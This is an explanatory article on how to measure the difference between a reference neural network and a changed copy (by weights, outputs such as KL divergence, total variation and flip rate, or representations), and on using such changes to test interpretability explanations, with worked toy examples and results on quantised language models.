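# Measuring how far one trained neural network differs from another, and using the measurement to test explanations

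## What can differ between two trained networks?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. To set them, a training program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a file of numbers, thousands of them for a toy image classifier and often hundreds of billions for a large language model. People usually go on to make another version by rounding the numbers to save memory, training further on new data, removing parts that seem unused, or repeating the whole training from a different starting point. They then want to know how far the changed model differs from the original, or reference, model.

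The answer also matters to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute. One way to check an explanation is to change the network and see whether the explanation changes too. This check is only as reliable as the measurement of the change, and the available measurements often disagree.

### A classifier small enough to work out by hand

Take a picture with two pixels, of brightness $x_1$ on the left and $x_2$ on the right, and a network that decides which pixel is brighter. In the notation of Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, a simple network is a chain of layers. Layer $\ell$ takes the list of numbers $a_{\ell-1}$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W_\ell$, adds a list of constants $b_\ell$ (the biases, which usually count as weights too) and replaces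 every negative result with zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell\, a_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$$

The last layer skips the ReLU. Its outputs are the logits, one raw score for each class.

Give the two-pixel classifier one hidden layer with two units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and let the logits be $z_{\text{left}} = 2h_1$ and $z_{\text{right}} = 2h_2$, with all biases zero. For a picture with brightnesses 0.9 and 0.4, the hidden activations are (0.5, 0) and the logits are (1, 0). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

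$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

This gives "left" a probability of about 0.73 and "right" about 0.27, so the network's top choice is "left". A language model computes probabilities the same way, but its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and each probability is that token's chance of coming next.

### Weights, function, representation

Two trained networks can differ in their weights, their function or their representations. The weights are the numbers stored in a network's file, and the distance between two sets of weights is usually the Euclidean length of their difference. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the arithmetic that produces it. The representation is what a hidden layer produces on a fixed set of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes it as a matrix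 with one row per input and one column per unit.

These comparisons differ in the access they require. Measuring weight distance requires both networks' weights but no data. Comparing functions usually requires only sending both models the same inputs and comparing their outputs. This works for a commercial model behind an interface, although an interface that returns only a final answer supports cruder comparisons than one that returns probabilities. Some functional measures use gradients, which, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, require access to the model's internals. Comparing representations requires recording activations while the network runs, which in practice means having the weights or help from someone who has them.

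Two changes to the classifier show that a larger weight distance doesn't always mean a larger change in what the network does. The first swaps the two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The logits stay exactly the same for every possible picture, but the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights is about 5.7, more than the length of the original weight vector (about 3.5). The second starts again from the original network and sets the bias on the "left" logit to −1.2. The weight distance is only 1.2 and the hidden activations are the same on every input, but the logits for the example picture become (−0.2, 0), the probability of "left" falls to about 0.45, and the answer flips.

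The measured difference between two models also depends on the choice of inputs. The biased classifier disagrees with the original only when the left pixel is brighter by less than 0.6. On a test set of high-contrast pictures, its flip rate, the share of inputs on which the two models' top choices differ, would be zero. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy.

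Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different outputs on some inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference (as it does with the added bias). The reverse does not hold, because networks with quite different activations can give similar outputs. For example, if we add a third hidden unit to the classifier and set its outgoing weights to zero, the unit becomes part of the representation but contributes nothing to any output.

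In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained tiny ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They described each network's representation by a table of similarities between its responses to different inputs. Larger networks that implement the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables, while networks that implement different functions could have highly correlated ones. All of these networks are very small and have a single hidden layer, and the result shows what can happen, not what training usually produces. Still, it is enough to show that neither a network's representation nor its function can be treated as a stand-in for the other.

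### Where the changed model comes from

A perturbation is any change to a network's weights. Common perturbations range from adding slight noise to training again from scratch. For weight distance, it matters most whether each weight in the changed model still has a counterpart in the reference model.

| Perturbation | What it does | Does each weight keep a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds a small random number to each weight | Yes |
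| Quantisation | Rounds weights to a small set of allowed values | Yes |
| Pruning | Sets some weights to zero, or removes whole units | Yes for zeroed weights; removed units leave gaps |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on new data | Yes |
| Earlier checkpoint | Loads a copy saved earlier in the same training run | Yes |
| Re-initialising layers | Replaces the weights of some or all layers with fresh random values | Yes in untouched layers; in the others only the position survives |
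| Retraining from another seed | Trains again from different random starting weights | No |

Retrained networks are hard to compare unit by unit. Independent runs of the same recipe yield different weights but similar performance, as Ito and colleagues put it, and the 40th hidden unit of one run need not do the same job as the 40th unit of another. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, as in the swapped classifier. (Zhao (2025) surveys other rearrangements that leave the function unchanged in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.) Researchers therefore start by matching units across networks. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early attempt, pairs units by how strongly their activations correlate. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) instead gives each hidden unit a signature made of its incoming and outgoing weights, then reorders the units of every network to bring the signatures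 as close together as possible. Such a matching is an estimate, so some of the remaining distance may reflect a poor match. Fine-tuned networks don't need matching, since each weight has moved from a known starting value.

Re-initialised layers are an intermediate case. The old weights can be subtracted from the new ones because the matrices have the same shape, but we learn little from the result beyond the magnitudes of the two sets of weights, since each random weight is unrelated to the learned weight it replaced.

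### When a score is a distance

People call many of these scores distances, and mathematicians are stricter about the word. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, set out the conditions for a metric. For any networks $A$, $B$ and $C$:

$$d(A,B) = 0 \iff A \sim B$$
$$d(A,B) = d(B,A)$$
$$d(A,B) \le d(A,C) + d(C,B)$$

The score is zero only for identical objects and is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the score between two networks is never greater than the sum of their scores with a third network.

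The symbol $\sim$ in the first line means "counts as identical to", and what counts is a choice. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, the swapped classifier is a different network. Under the smallest distance over all orderings of the hidden units, it is the same network. Both distances are valid, but they are between different objects. The flip rate is looser still, since it is zero for two models that always agree on the top answer, even if one is 51% sure and the other 99%.

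Some measures of the difference between two networks are asymmetric, meaning that the result can change when the networks are exchanged. One example is predicting one network's activations from the other's by linear regression and reporting $R^2$, the share of the variation that the prediction captures. Williams and colleagues point out that exchanging the networks changes this score. KL divergence, a standard measure for comparing predicted probabilities, is also asymmetric. This need not be a defect when one network is a fixed reference model, because the two networks already have different roles, but the write-up has to state the direction of the calculation.

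Squared distance violates the triangle inequality, since the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. Several popular scores for comparing representations also violate it, according to Williams and colleagues, who show that a small modification often fixes this. Clustering hundreds of networks relies on the inequality, because two networks that are both close to a third should be close to each other. Perturbing a network in stages and adding up the steps to bound the total change relies on it too. A score that violates the inequality can still be useful for a single comparison between a model and its quantised copy.

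### Explanations, and why changing the model should test them

Much of the work on testing explanations concerns attributions, which give every input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its part in a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline input, often a black image, that stands for the absence of a signal. For an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and baseline $x'$, the attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output.

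The definition doesn't specify how to compute a contribution. The simplest candidate is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. For the two-pixel classifier and the example picture, the gradient of the "left" logit is (2, −2), so brightening the left pixel raises the logit and brightening the right pixel lowers it. But the gradient can be zero even when a feature contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of $x = 0$. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled. Here that gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output.

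Two sensible methods can give different scores for the same prediction, and looking at the scores doesn't show which to believe. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately describe how the model reached its prediction. Its example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the forecast. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation wouldn't need one.

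Changing the model offers a way around this. If an explanation describes what a model computes, then a different computation should, in general, get a different explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient, which serves as the explanation, is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. The paper contrasts this with an edge detector, a standard image filter that outlines the objects in a photograph without using a trained model. Its outlines look strikingly like the output of some attribution methods. Replacing a classifier's weights leaves the outlines unchanged, which is one way to show that they don't explain the classifier. The paper's randomisation test applies the same check to real attribution methods.

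The same reasoning applies beyond attributions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead fish in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity using the then-standard analysis. The paper reports a similar test on a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A small classifier trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict, to some extent, whether a sentence was positive or negative. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, so this kind of success isn't by itself evidence of what a trained network has learned.

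An explanation that stays the same when the relevant computation changes can't be describing that computation. But an explanation can pass this test and still be worthless, since random noise also changes every time.

A less obvious gap in the argument is that "the model changed" could refer to its weights or its outputs. Swapping the hidden units of the two-pixel classifier changes the weights a lot but not the outputs, so the gradient correctly stays at (2, −2). Sundararajan and colleagues require this of attribution methods under the name implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must get identical attributions. A test that counted the swap as a large change would wrongly fail the gradient for staying the same.

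With the bias of −1.2, the prediction flips, but the gradient of the "left" logit is still (2, −2). The gradient is correct about the slopes but doesn't help explain why the prediction flipped. Adebayo and colleagues observe that every method ignores some changes. They sensibly treat this as grounds for rejecting a method when the changes it ignores matter to the task.

An account of what the hidden units do should change when the representation changes, even if every output stays the same. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on this assumption, though they don't endorse it. The XOR networks make it hard to accept if "reasoning process" includes the hidden activations.

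Randomising a layer's weights can have little effect on a network's outputs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, randomised individual layers in ResNet-34, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and found that each class's logits before and after remained clearly correlated. ResNets have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer as well as through it, so much of the signal bypassed the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the output, the attribution map also stayed largely the same. Someone who knew only that the layer had lost everything it learned would blame the attribution method for the unchanged map, even though the network's outputs had barely changed either.

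## How is a difference in outputs measured?

A classifier's outputs on a set of inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per class. The measures below compare two such tables and differ mainly in whether they use the logits, the probabilities or only the top choice.

### Comparing scores and probabilities

Write $p_{i,c}$ for the probability that the reference model gives to class $c$ on input $i$, and $q_{i,c}$ for the changed model's probability. The simplest measure is the mean squared difference over $N$ inputs and $C$ classes:

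$$\mathrm{MSD} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(p_{i,c}-q_{i,c}\right)^2$$

The same formula works on logits, and Klabunde and colleagues cite some studies that compare logits and others that compare probabilities. The two choices can give different results. If we add 10 to both logits of the two-pixel classifier, the mean squared difference between the old and new logits is 100, but every probability stays the same, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. When we compare probabilities, the squared difference can be tiny even if a small probability changes by a large factor. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, the token becomes a hundred times rarer, but the squared difference is only about one millionth.

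KL divergence uses ratios instead of differences. For a single input it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

KL is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is the extra message length that results from compressing data from $p$ with a code designed for $q$.

The weights $p_c$ come from the first distribution, so swapping the models changes the result. Most comparisons put the reference model first, which weights the disagreement on each token by the probability the reference model gave it. KL has no upper limit. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to one in a billion, that token alone contributes about 0.16 nats, and if it falls to zero, KL is infinite.

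This sensitivity to rare tokens is one reason why Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, used two other measures to compare language models with their quantised copies. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit (0.69 nats). Total variation is simpler:

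$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_c|p_c-q_c|$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. Qamar and colleagues prove that merging outcomes can't increase either measure. For example, if we add up the probabilities of the tokens that express the same answer, the distance between the two models stays the same or shrinks.

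Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{H}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_c\left(\sqrt{p_c}-\sqrt{q_c}\right)^2}$$

It also lies between 0 and 1. Total variation distance, Hellinger distance and the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence are metrics in the strict sense, but KL divergence is not.

### Comparing top choices

The flip rate ignores everything but the top choice:

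$$\mathrm{flip}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[\arg\max_c p_{i,c}\neq\arg\max_c q_{i,c}\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the two top choices differ and 0 otherwise. The measure is also called disagreement or churn. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the models' accuracy limits its range. For example, two models that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10% of inputs.

Some agreement is also due to chance. Suppose two models each answer "left" on 90 of 100 pictures and "right" on 10. Even if their answers were unrelated, we would expect them to agree on 82% of pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the expected agreement $p_e$:

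$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If these two models agree on 90 pictures, kappa is 0.44. With the same 90% agreement but an even split between "left" and "right", it would be 0.80. Kappa is undefined when both models give the same single answer to every input, since $p_e$ is then 1. Qamar and colleagues found two small language models that answered "true" to every question in a reading test at every level of quantisation. Their flip rate was therefore always zero, which made it uninformative.

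### Two changes worked through

A choice among three tokens can illustrate two kinds of change. In the first, the reference model gives two of the tokens nearly equal probabilities, and the changed model reverses their order. In the second, the reference model gives one token a high probability, and the changed model gives it a lower one.

| Measure | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) |
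|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | 0.0017 | 0.020 |
| KL, reference model first | 0.005 nats | 0.116 nats |
| KL, changed model first | 0.005 nats | 0.154 nats |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.001 nats | 0.032 nats |
| Hellinger distance | 0.036 | 0.182 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Does the top choice flip? | Yes | No |

Every divergence is larger for the second change, but only the first change flips the top choice. The second change is 4 times as large as the first by total variation and 22 times as large by KL divergence.

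The margin between the two leading probabilities explains the flip. Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top choice can flip only if total variation is at least half the margin. The leading token's probability can fall by at most the total variation, and its rival's can rise by at most the same amount, so together they can close a gap of at most twice the total variation. The first change had a total variation of 0.05, above the minimum of 0.025 for a flip. The second had a total variation of 0.20, below its minimum of 0.425, so it could not flip the top choice.

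### Scoring language models on the same text

A language model predicts each token from the text before it. If two models write their own continuations, they predict from different texts once they choose different tokens. After that, a difference in their probabilities may be due to the text rather than the models.

Teacher forcing avoids this. The experimenter fixes a text in advance, which can be the reference model's own output or something a person wrote. At each position, both models receive the same preceding tokens and produce probabilities for the next one. The experimenter records the divergence and whether the top choices differ, then supplies the next token of the fixed text, whatever either model preferred. The reported figures are averages over all $T$ positions:

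$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t),\qquad \overline{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{TV}(p_t,q_t)$$

Teacher forcing doesn't show what happens after a model departs from the fixed text. One changed token may leave the final answer the same or lead to a very different one.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that scores only the tokens of a model's response, since averaging over the prompt mixes in tokens that the model never has to produce. One of the paper's models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so storing the reference probabilities for a million positions takes about 500 gigabytes. Keeping only the 60 most likely tokens at each position reduces this to less than half a gigabyte. Felicio keeps the top 64 and combines the rest into a single remainder. By the merging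 result, this can only understate the divergence, and the median shortfall was 0.3% for KL and 0.1% for total variation.

Felicio also found two ways a comparison can go wrong. When chat models continued raw encyclopedia text, many of them fell into loops, and the flip rate at a given KL was about a tenth of its usual level. Felicio discarded those texts. Common 16-bit arithmetic also rounds logits so coarsely that the top two tokens sometimes tie (at about 1% of positions in a typical case). At the smallest perturbations, most flips came from such ties.

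### One vector per model

Token-by-token comparison requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and many don't. It also becomes expensive with many models, because every pair needs its own comparison. Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, avoid both problems by recording only how probable each model finds each whole text. For model $i$ and texts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the log-likelihood vector is

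$$\ell_i=\left(\log p_i(x_1),\dots,\log p_i(x_N)\right)$$

They subtract each model's own average from its vector, and then subtract the average vector over all models. If the results are $q_i$ and $q_j$ for two models, then

$$\frac{\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2}{N}\approx 2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)$$

When two models are close together, a short expansion shows why a squared distance approximates KL, which is an average of log-ratios. Let $d(x)=\log p_i(x)-\log p_j(x)$. The average of $d$ over texts drawn from $p_i$ is the KL divergence. The average of $e^{-d}$ over the same texts is exactly 1, because the probabilities under $p_j$ add up to 1. For small $d$, $e^{-d}\approx 1-d+d^2/2$, so the average of $d$ is about half the average of $d^2$, and this is close to half the variance of $d$. The squared distance between the centred vectors, divided by $N$, estimates this variance.

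Oyama and colleagues computed the vectors for 1,018 models on 10,000 texts of about 970 bytes each. A model with 7 billion weights took about 10 minutes. Because the total for a text grows with its length, they divide by the average number of bytes and report bits per byte.

The derivation assumes that both models are close to the source of the texts, but the log-ratios over a long text are often large, so the approximation needs checking. For 287 models with the same tokens, the squared distances had a correlation of 0.904 with a second estimate of KL built from token-level probabilities. This is good evidence that the distances rank pairs of models roughly correctly, but weaker evidence for the exact values, because the second estimate is also an approximation. The distance is also symmetric, so it can't reproduce the asymmetry of KL. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence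 in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to training checkpoints and quantised copies, and collects typical values for each kind of change.

### Answers that change while accuracy doesn't

For years, people who compressed language models mostly checked the result by its accuracy on standard tests. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this can miss many changes in individual answers. They used seven tests to compare models with copies made by six quantisation schemes. Accuracy changed by 2 percentage points at most, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which kept 8 bits per weight, left both accuracy and individual answers nearly unchanged.

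Their definition of a flip is narrower than the one above. It counts answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, but not from one wrong answer to another. Including changes between wrong answers would raise their figures by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

The gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because most answers are right to begin with, and only one of the three options a wrong answer could change to is right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin between the two most probable options. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. Under one form of 4-bit quantisation, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

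At those rates, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 test questions right would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of the changed wrong answers become right, the model gains about 18 right answers. Accuracy then falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues find that the share of changed wrong answers that become right is usually above a third, which brings the gains even closer to the losses.

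Perplexity, the other common check, can hide changes in the same way. It depends on the average log-probability of the correct next tokens, so decreases on some tokens can cancel increases on others. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that behaviour shifted after quantisation even when accuracy and perplexity did not change.

Dutta and colleagues proposed reporting KL and flips alongside accuracy, and found that the two rank compressed models almost identically on MMLU (a rank correlation of 0.981). Neither measures quality, however. Nikolić and colleagues write the score of a quantised copy on $N$ questions as

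$$\text{score}_{\text{copy}}=\text{score}_{\text{reference}}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

$V$ is the number of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, and $f$ is the share of those that the copy answers correctly. With 10 such questions out of 100, the score can rise by as much as 10 points, fall by as much as 10, or stay the same.

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantised copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of a coding model, Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all copies of each model, higher KL was associated with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86, respectively). Among the copies closest to the reference, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. In that group, KL still correlated with $V$ but had little relation to $f$. They chose the KL cutoff for this group so that the correlation would be insignificant, which makes the result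 partly circular. However, when they redefined the group as the copies that kept at least 99% of the reference score, the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. With 16 to 22 copies in each group, the tests could have missed a modest real correlation.

Felicio gives a more extreme case, in which two pruning methods produced the same KL divergence from the original Gemma-3-4B on school maths problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One method lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

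### From KL to flips: the square root

Published comparisons usually give KL, but someone replacing a model often wants to know how many of its choices will change. Felicio measured both on 802 altered copies of 19 language models with 1 to 72 billion weights. There were nine kinds of alteration: plain rounding, two more careful quantisation methods, three pruning methods, quantisation of the stored attention values (the KV cache), removal of whole layers, and random noise. The five corpora were school maths, general knowledge questions, a mixture of the two with the general knowledge questions translated into Portuguese, model-written continuations of Wikipedia articles, and the articles' real text. Felicio did not test every model on every corpus, and treats the 54 combinations of model and corpus, not the 802 copies, as the independent evidence.

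Within one such combination, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL. To see why, suppose the perturbation adds $\epsilon u_v$ to the logit of each token $v$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. The new probabilities are

$$q_v=\frac{p_v e^{\epsilon u_v}}{\sum_w p_w e^{\epsilon u_w}}$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\log\sum_w p_w e^{\epsilon u_w}-\epsilon\sum_w p_w u_w$$

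For small $\epsilon$, the first term is approximately $\epsilon\sum_w p_w u_w+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(u)$, where the variance weights each token by its probability. The parts proportional to $\epsilon$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(u)$$

So doubling the perturbation quadruples KL. (A similar expansion in the weights uses the Fisher matrix.)

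Flips grow more slowly. The gap between the top two logits changes by $\epsilon(u_1-u_2)$, and the top choice flips if the gap shrinks by more than its own size. Let $\rho$ be the density of positions with a gap near zero, meaning the share of positions per unit of gap. Then about $\rho\,\epsilon|u_1-u_2|$ of the positions have a gap small enough to flip. In about half of them the perturbation widens the gap instead, so

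$$\mathrm{flip}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho\,\epsilon\,|u_1-u_2|$$

with $|u_1-u_2|$ averaged over positions. The flip rate is proportional to $\epsilon$ and KL to $\epsilon^2$, so the flip rate is proportional to the square root of KL. If KL quadruples, we should expect twice as many flips.

The average exponent ranged from 0.48 on real Wikipedia text to 0.53 on maths, close to the derived value of 0.5. All nine kinds of perturbation stayed within 5.5% of a shared curve on average. The relation held from about 0.001 to 0.25 nats, which covers most quantisation to 4 bits or more. Above 0.25 nats, the flip rate grew faster than the square root. With 2 bits per weight, at least 94% of top choices flipped, so the rate could hardly rise further.

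### Why the same KL can mean different numbers of flips

The ratio of flips to the square root of KL varied from 0.13 to 0.57 across the 54 combinations, a fourfold range. Even for a single model, changing the corpus could change the ratio by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

Most of this comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 nats at every position of one text. In a second text it is 0.1 nats at a tenth of the positions and zero elsewhere. Both texts have an average KL of 0.01. But flips follow the square root at each position, and the average of those square roots is 0.1 for the first text and about 0.03 for the second. With similar margins, we should expect about three times as many flips in the first text. Felicio separates this effect from the others with an exact identity:

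$$\frac{\mathrm{flip}}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}}=\frac{\mathrm{flip}}{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}\times\frac{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{\overline{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}}\times\frac{\overline{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}}$$

The last ratio equals 1 when the divergence is the same at every position and falls as the divergence concentrates in a few positions. It was typically 0.38 on maths, where most tokens are nearly certain, and 0.75 on real Wikipedia text. It accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor (on a logarithmic scale).

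Total variation and Hellinger distance grow in proportion to $\epsilon$ at every position, so averaging them doesn't cause this problem. Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with $\epsilon^2$ and has nearly the same problem as KL. Across all 802 copies, the fraction of top choices that flipped, divided by the average total variation, had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the values lay between 0.89 and 1.29. So when the average total variation is 0.05, about 5% of top choices flip.

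No theorem requires a ratio near 1. Single positions can be far from it, as the worked changes show, and the strict upper bound that Felicio derives from the margin rule allows several times more flips than occurred. But a simple case suggests where the value comes from. If only two tokens compete and their logits differ by $g$, a small shift $\Delta$ in that gap produces a total variation of about $\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)|\Delta|$, where $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$ is the leading token's probability. If gaps of every size are equally common, with density $\rho$, the average is

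$$\rho\,|\Delta|\int_0^\infty\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,dg=\tfrac12\,\rho\,|\Delta|$$

which is exactly the flip rate derived above. Real models depart from this case in two ways. Small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that the two effects largely offset each other.

A result from Qamar and colleagues is only an apparent counterexample, because its two figures measure different things. One 4-bit copy of the model Teuken-7B had a total variation of 0.56 on a test of everyday physics, but only 4.84% of its answers flipped and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The total variation covers the whole vocabulary at the first token after the question, while a flip is a change between right and wrong in a choice between two complete answers. Much of the probability probably moved among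 tokens that had little to do with that choice.

### Tests on code and on new models

Before generating a new corpus of Python programs, Felicio registered five predictions for eight of the original models, in two batches. The square-root exponent and the ratio of flips to total variation stayed within their registered ranges for all eight, with ratios between 0.98 and 1.05. The other three predictions, all about KL, did badly:

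- The conversion factor, predicted from how concentrated the divergence was, missed by more than 15% for five of the eight models.
- The ratio of total variation to the square root of KL at each token left its expected range for four.
- At least one kind of perturbation strayed more than 5.5% from the shared KL curve in every model, by up to 43%.

The last test was strict, since only 38% of the original combinations would have passed it. Even so, the typical deviation on code was about three times as large as before. One cause was pruning half the weights, which spread the divergence more evenly over tokens than other methods did, so the average KL understated the flips. The typical deviation fell from 7.5% to 2.7% when measured against total variation.

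Total variation also failed in some cases. In a second registered test, on three new models, the ratio stayed in the expected band for 37 of 38 copies made with real quantisation software. But on code, the typical ratio across all copies fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and to just below the registered minimum of 0.99 for Granite. When Felicio used one corpus to predict flips on another, predictions from total variation were off by 10 to 16% and those from KL by 34 to 53%.

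These errors affect comparisons between published results. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with more flips also had the larger divergence. Within one model and corpus, ranking by KL was wrong for 0.2% of pairs, so KL works well for choosing among copies tested on the same text. Across models and corpora, it was wrong for 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. When both models can be run on the relevant text, it is better to count the flips directly, which takes no more computation than either divergence.

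The evidence comes almost entirely from compression and added noise. Felicio did not test fine-tuning, and expects the ratio to hold only when a perturbation shifts the logits much as random noise would. Removing layers already meets this condition less well than the other methods do.

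## What does the distance between two sets of weights tell us?

Unlike every measure in the previous section, weight distance can be computed from the two weight files without running either model. But as the two-pixel classifier showed, a larger distance does not necessarily mean a larger change in behaviour.

### The formulas

Write all the weights of the reference model as one long list $\theta$, those of the changed model as $\theta'$, and the difference as $\delta=\theta'-\theta$. The weight distance is the Euclidean length, or norm, of the difference:

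$$\lVert\delta\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2}$$

The distance between two sets of weights grows with the size of the model. Adding 0.01 to every weight gives a distance of 10 in a model with a million weights and 316 in a model with a billion. Dividing the distance, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, by the norm of the reference weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert$, gives the relative distance, which is 0.01 if every weight changes by 1%, whatever the model's size. Two unrelated random sets of weights with the same norm are almost at right angles when there are many weights, so their relative distance is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41.

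A single figure for the whole model can hide a large proportional change in a layer with small weights. A layer-by-layer version avoids this:

$$D_\ell=\frac{\lVert W'_\ell-W_\ell\rVert_F}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the Euclidean norm of all the entries in a matrix. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, use this measure, pooling all the matrices in a layer.

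With two changed copies of the same reference model, we can also ask whether their weights moved in the same direction:

$$\cos(\delta_A,\delta_B)=\frac{\delta_A\cdot\delta_B}{\lVert\delta_A\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For random directions in a model with a million weights, it typically differs from zero by about 0.001, so a cosine of 0.05 would be far larger than expected by chance. But the cause could still be unrelated to the training data. For example, weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which moves both copies in a shared direction.

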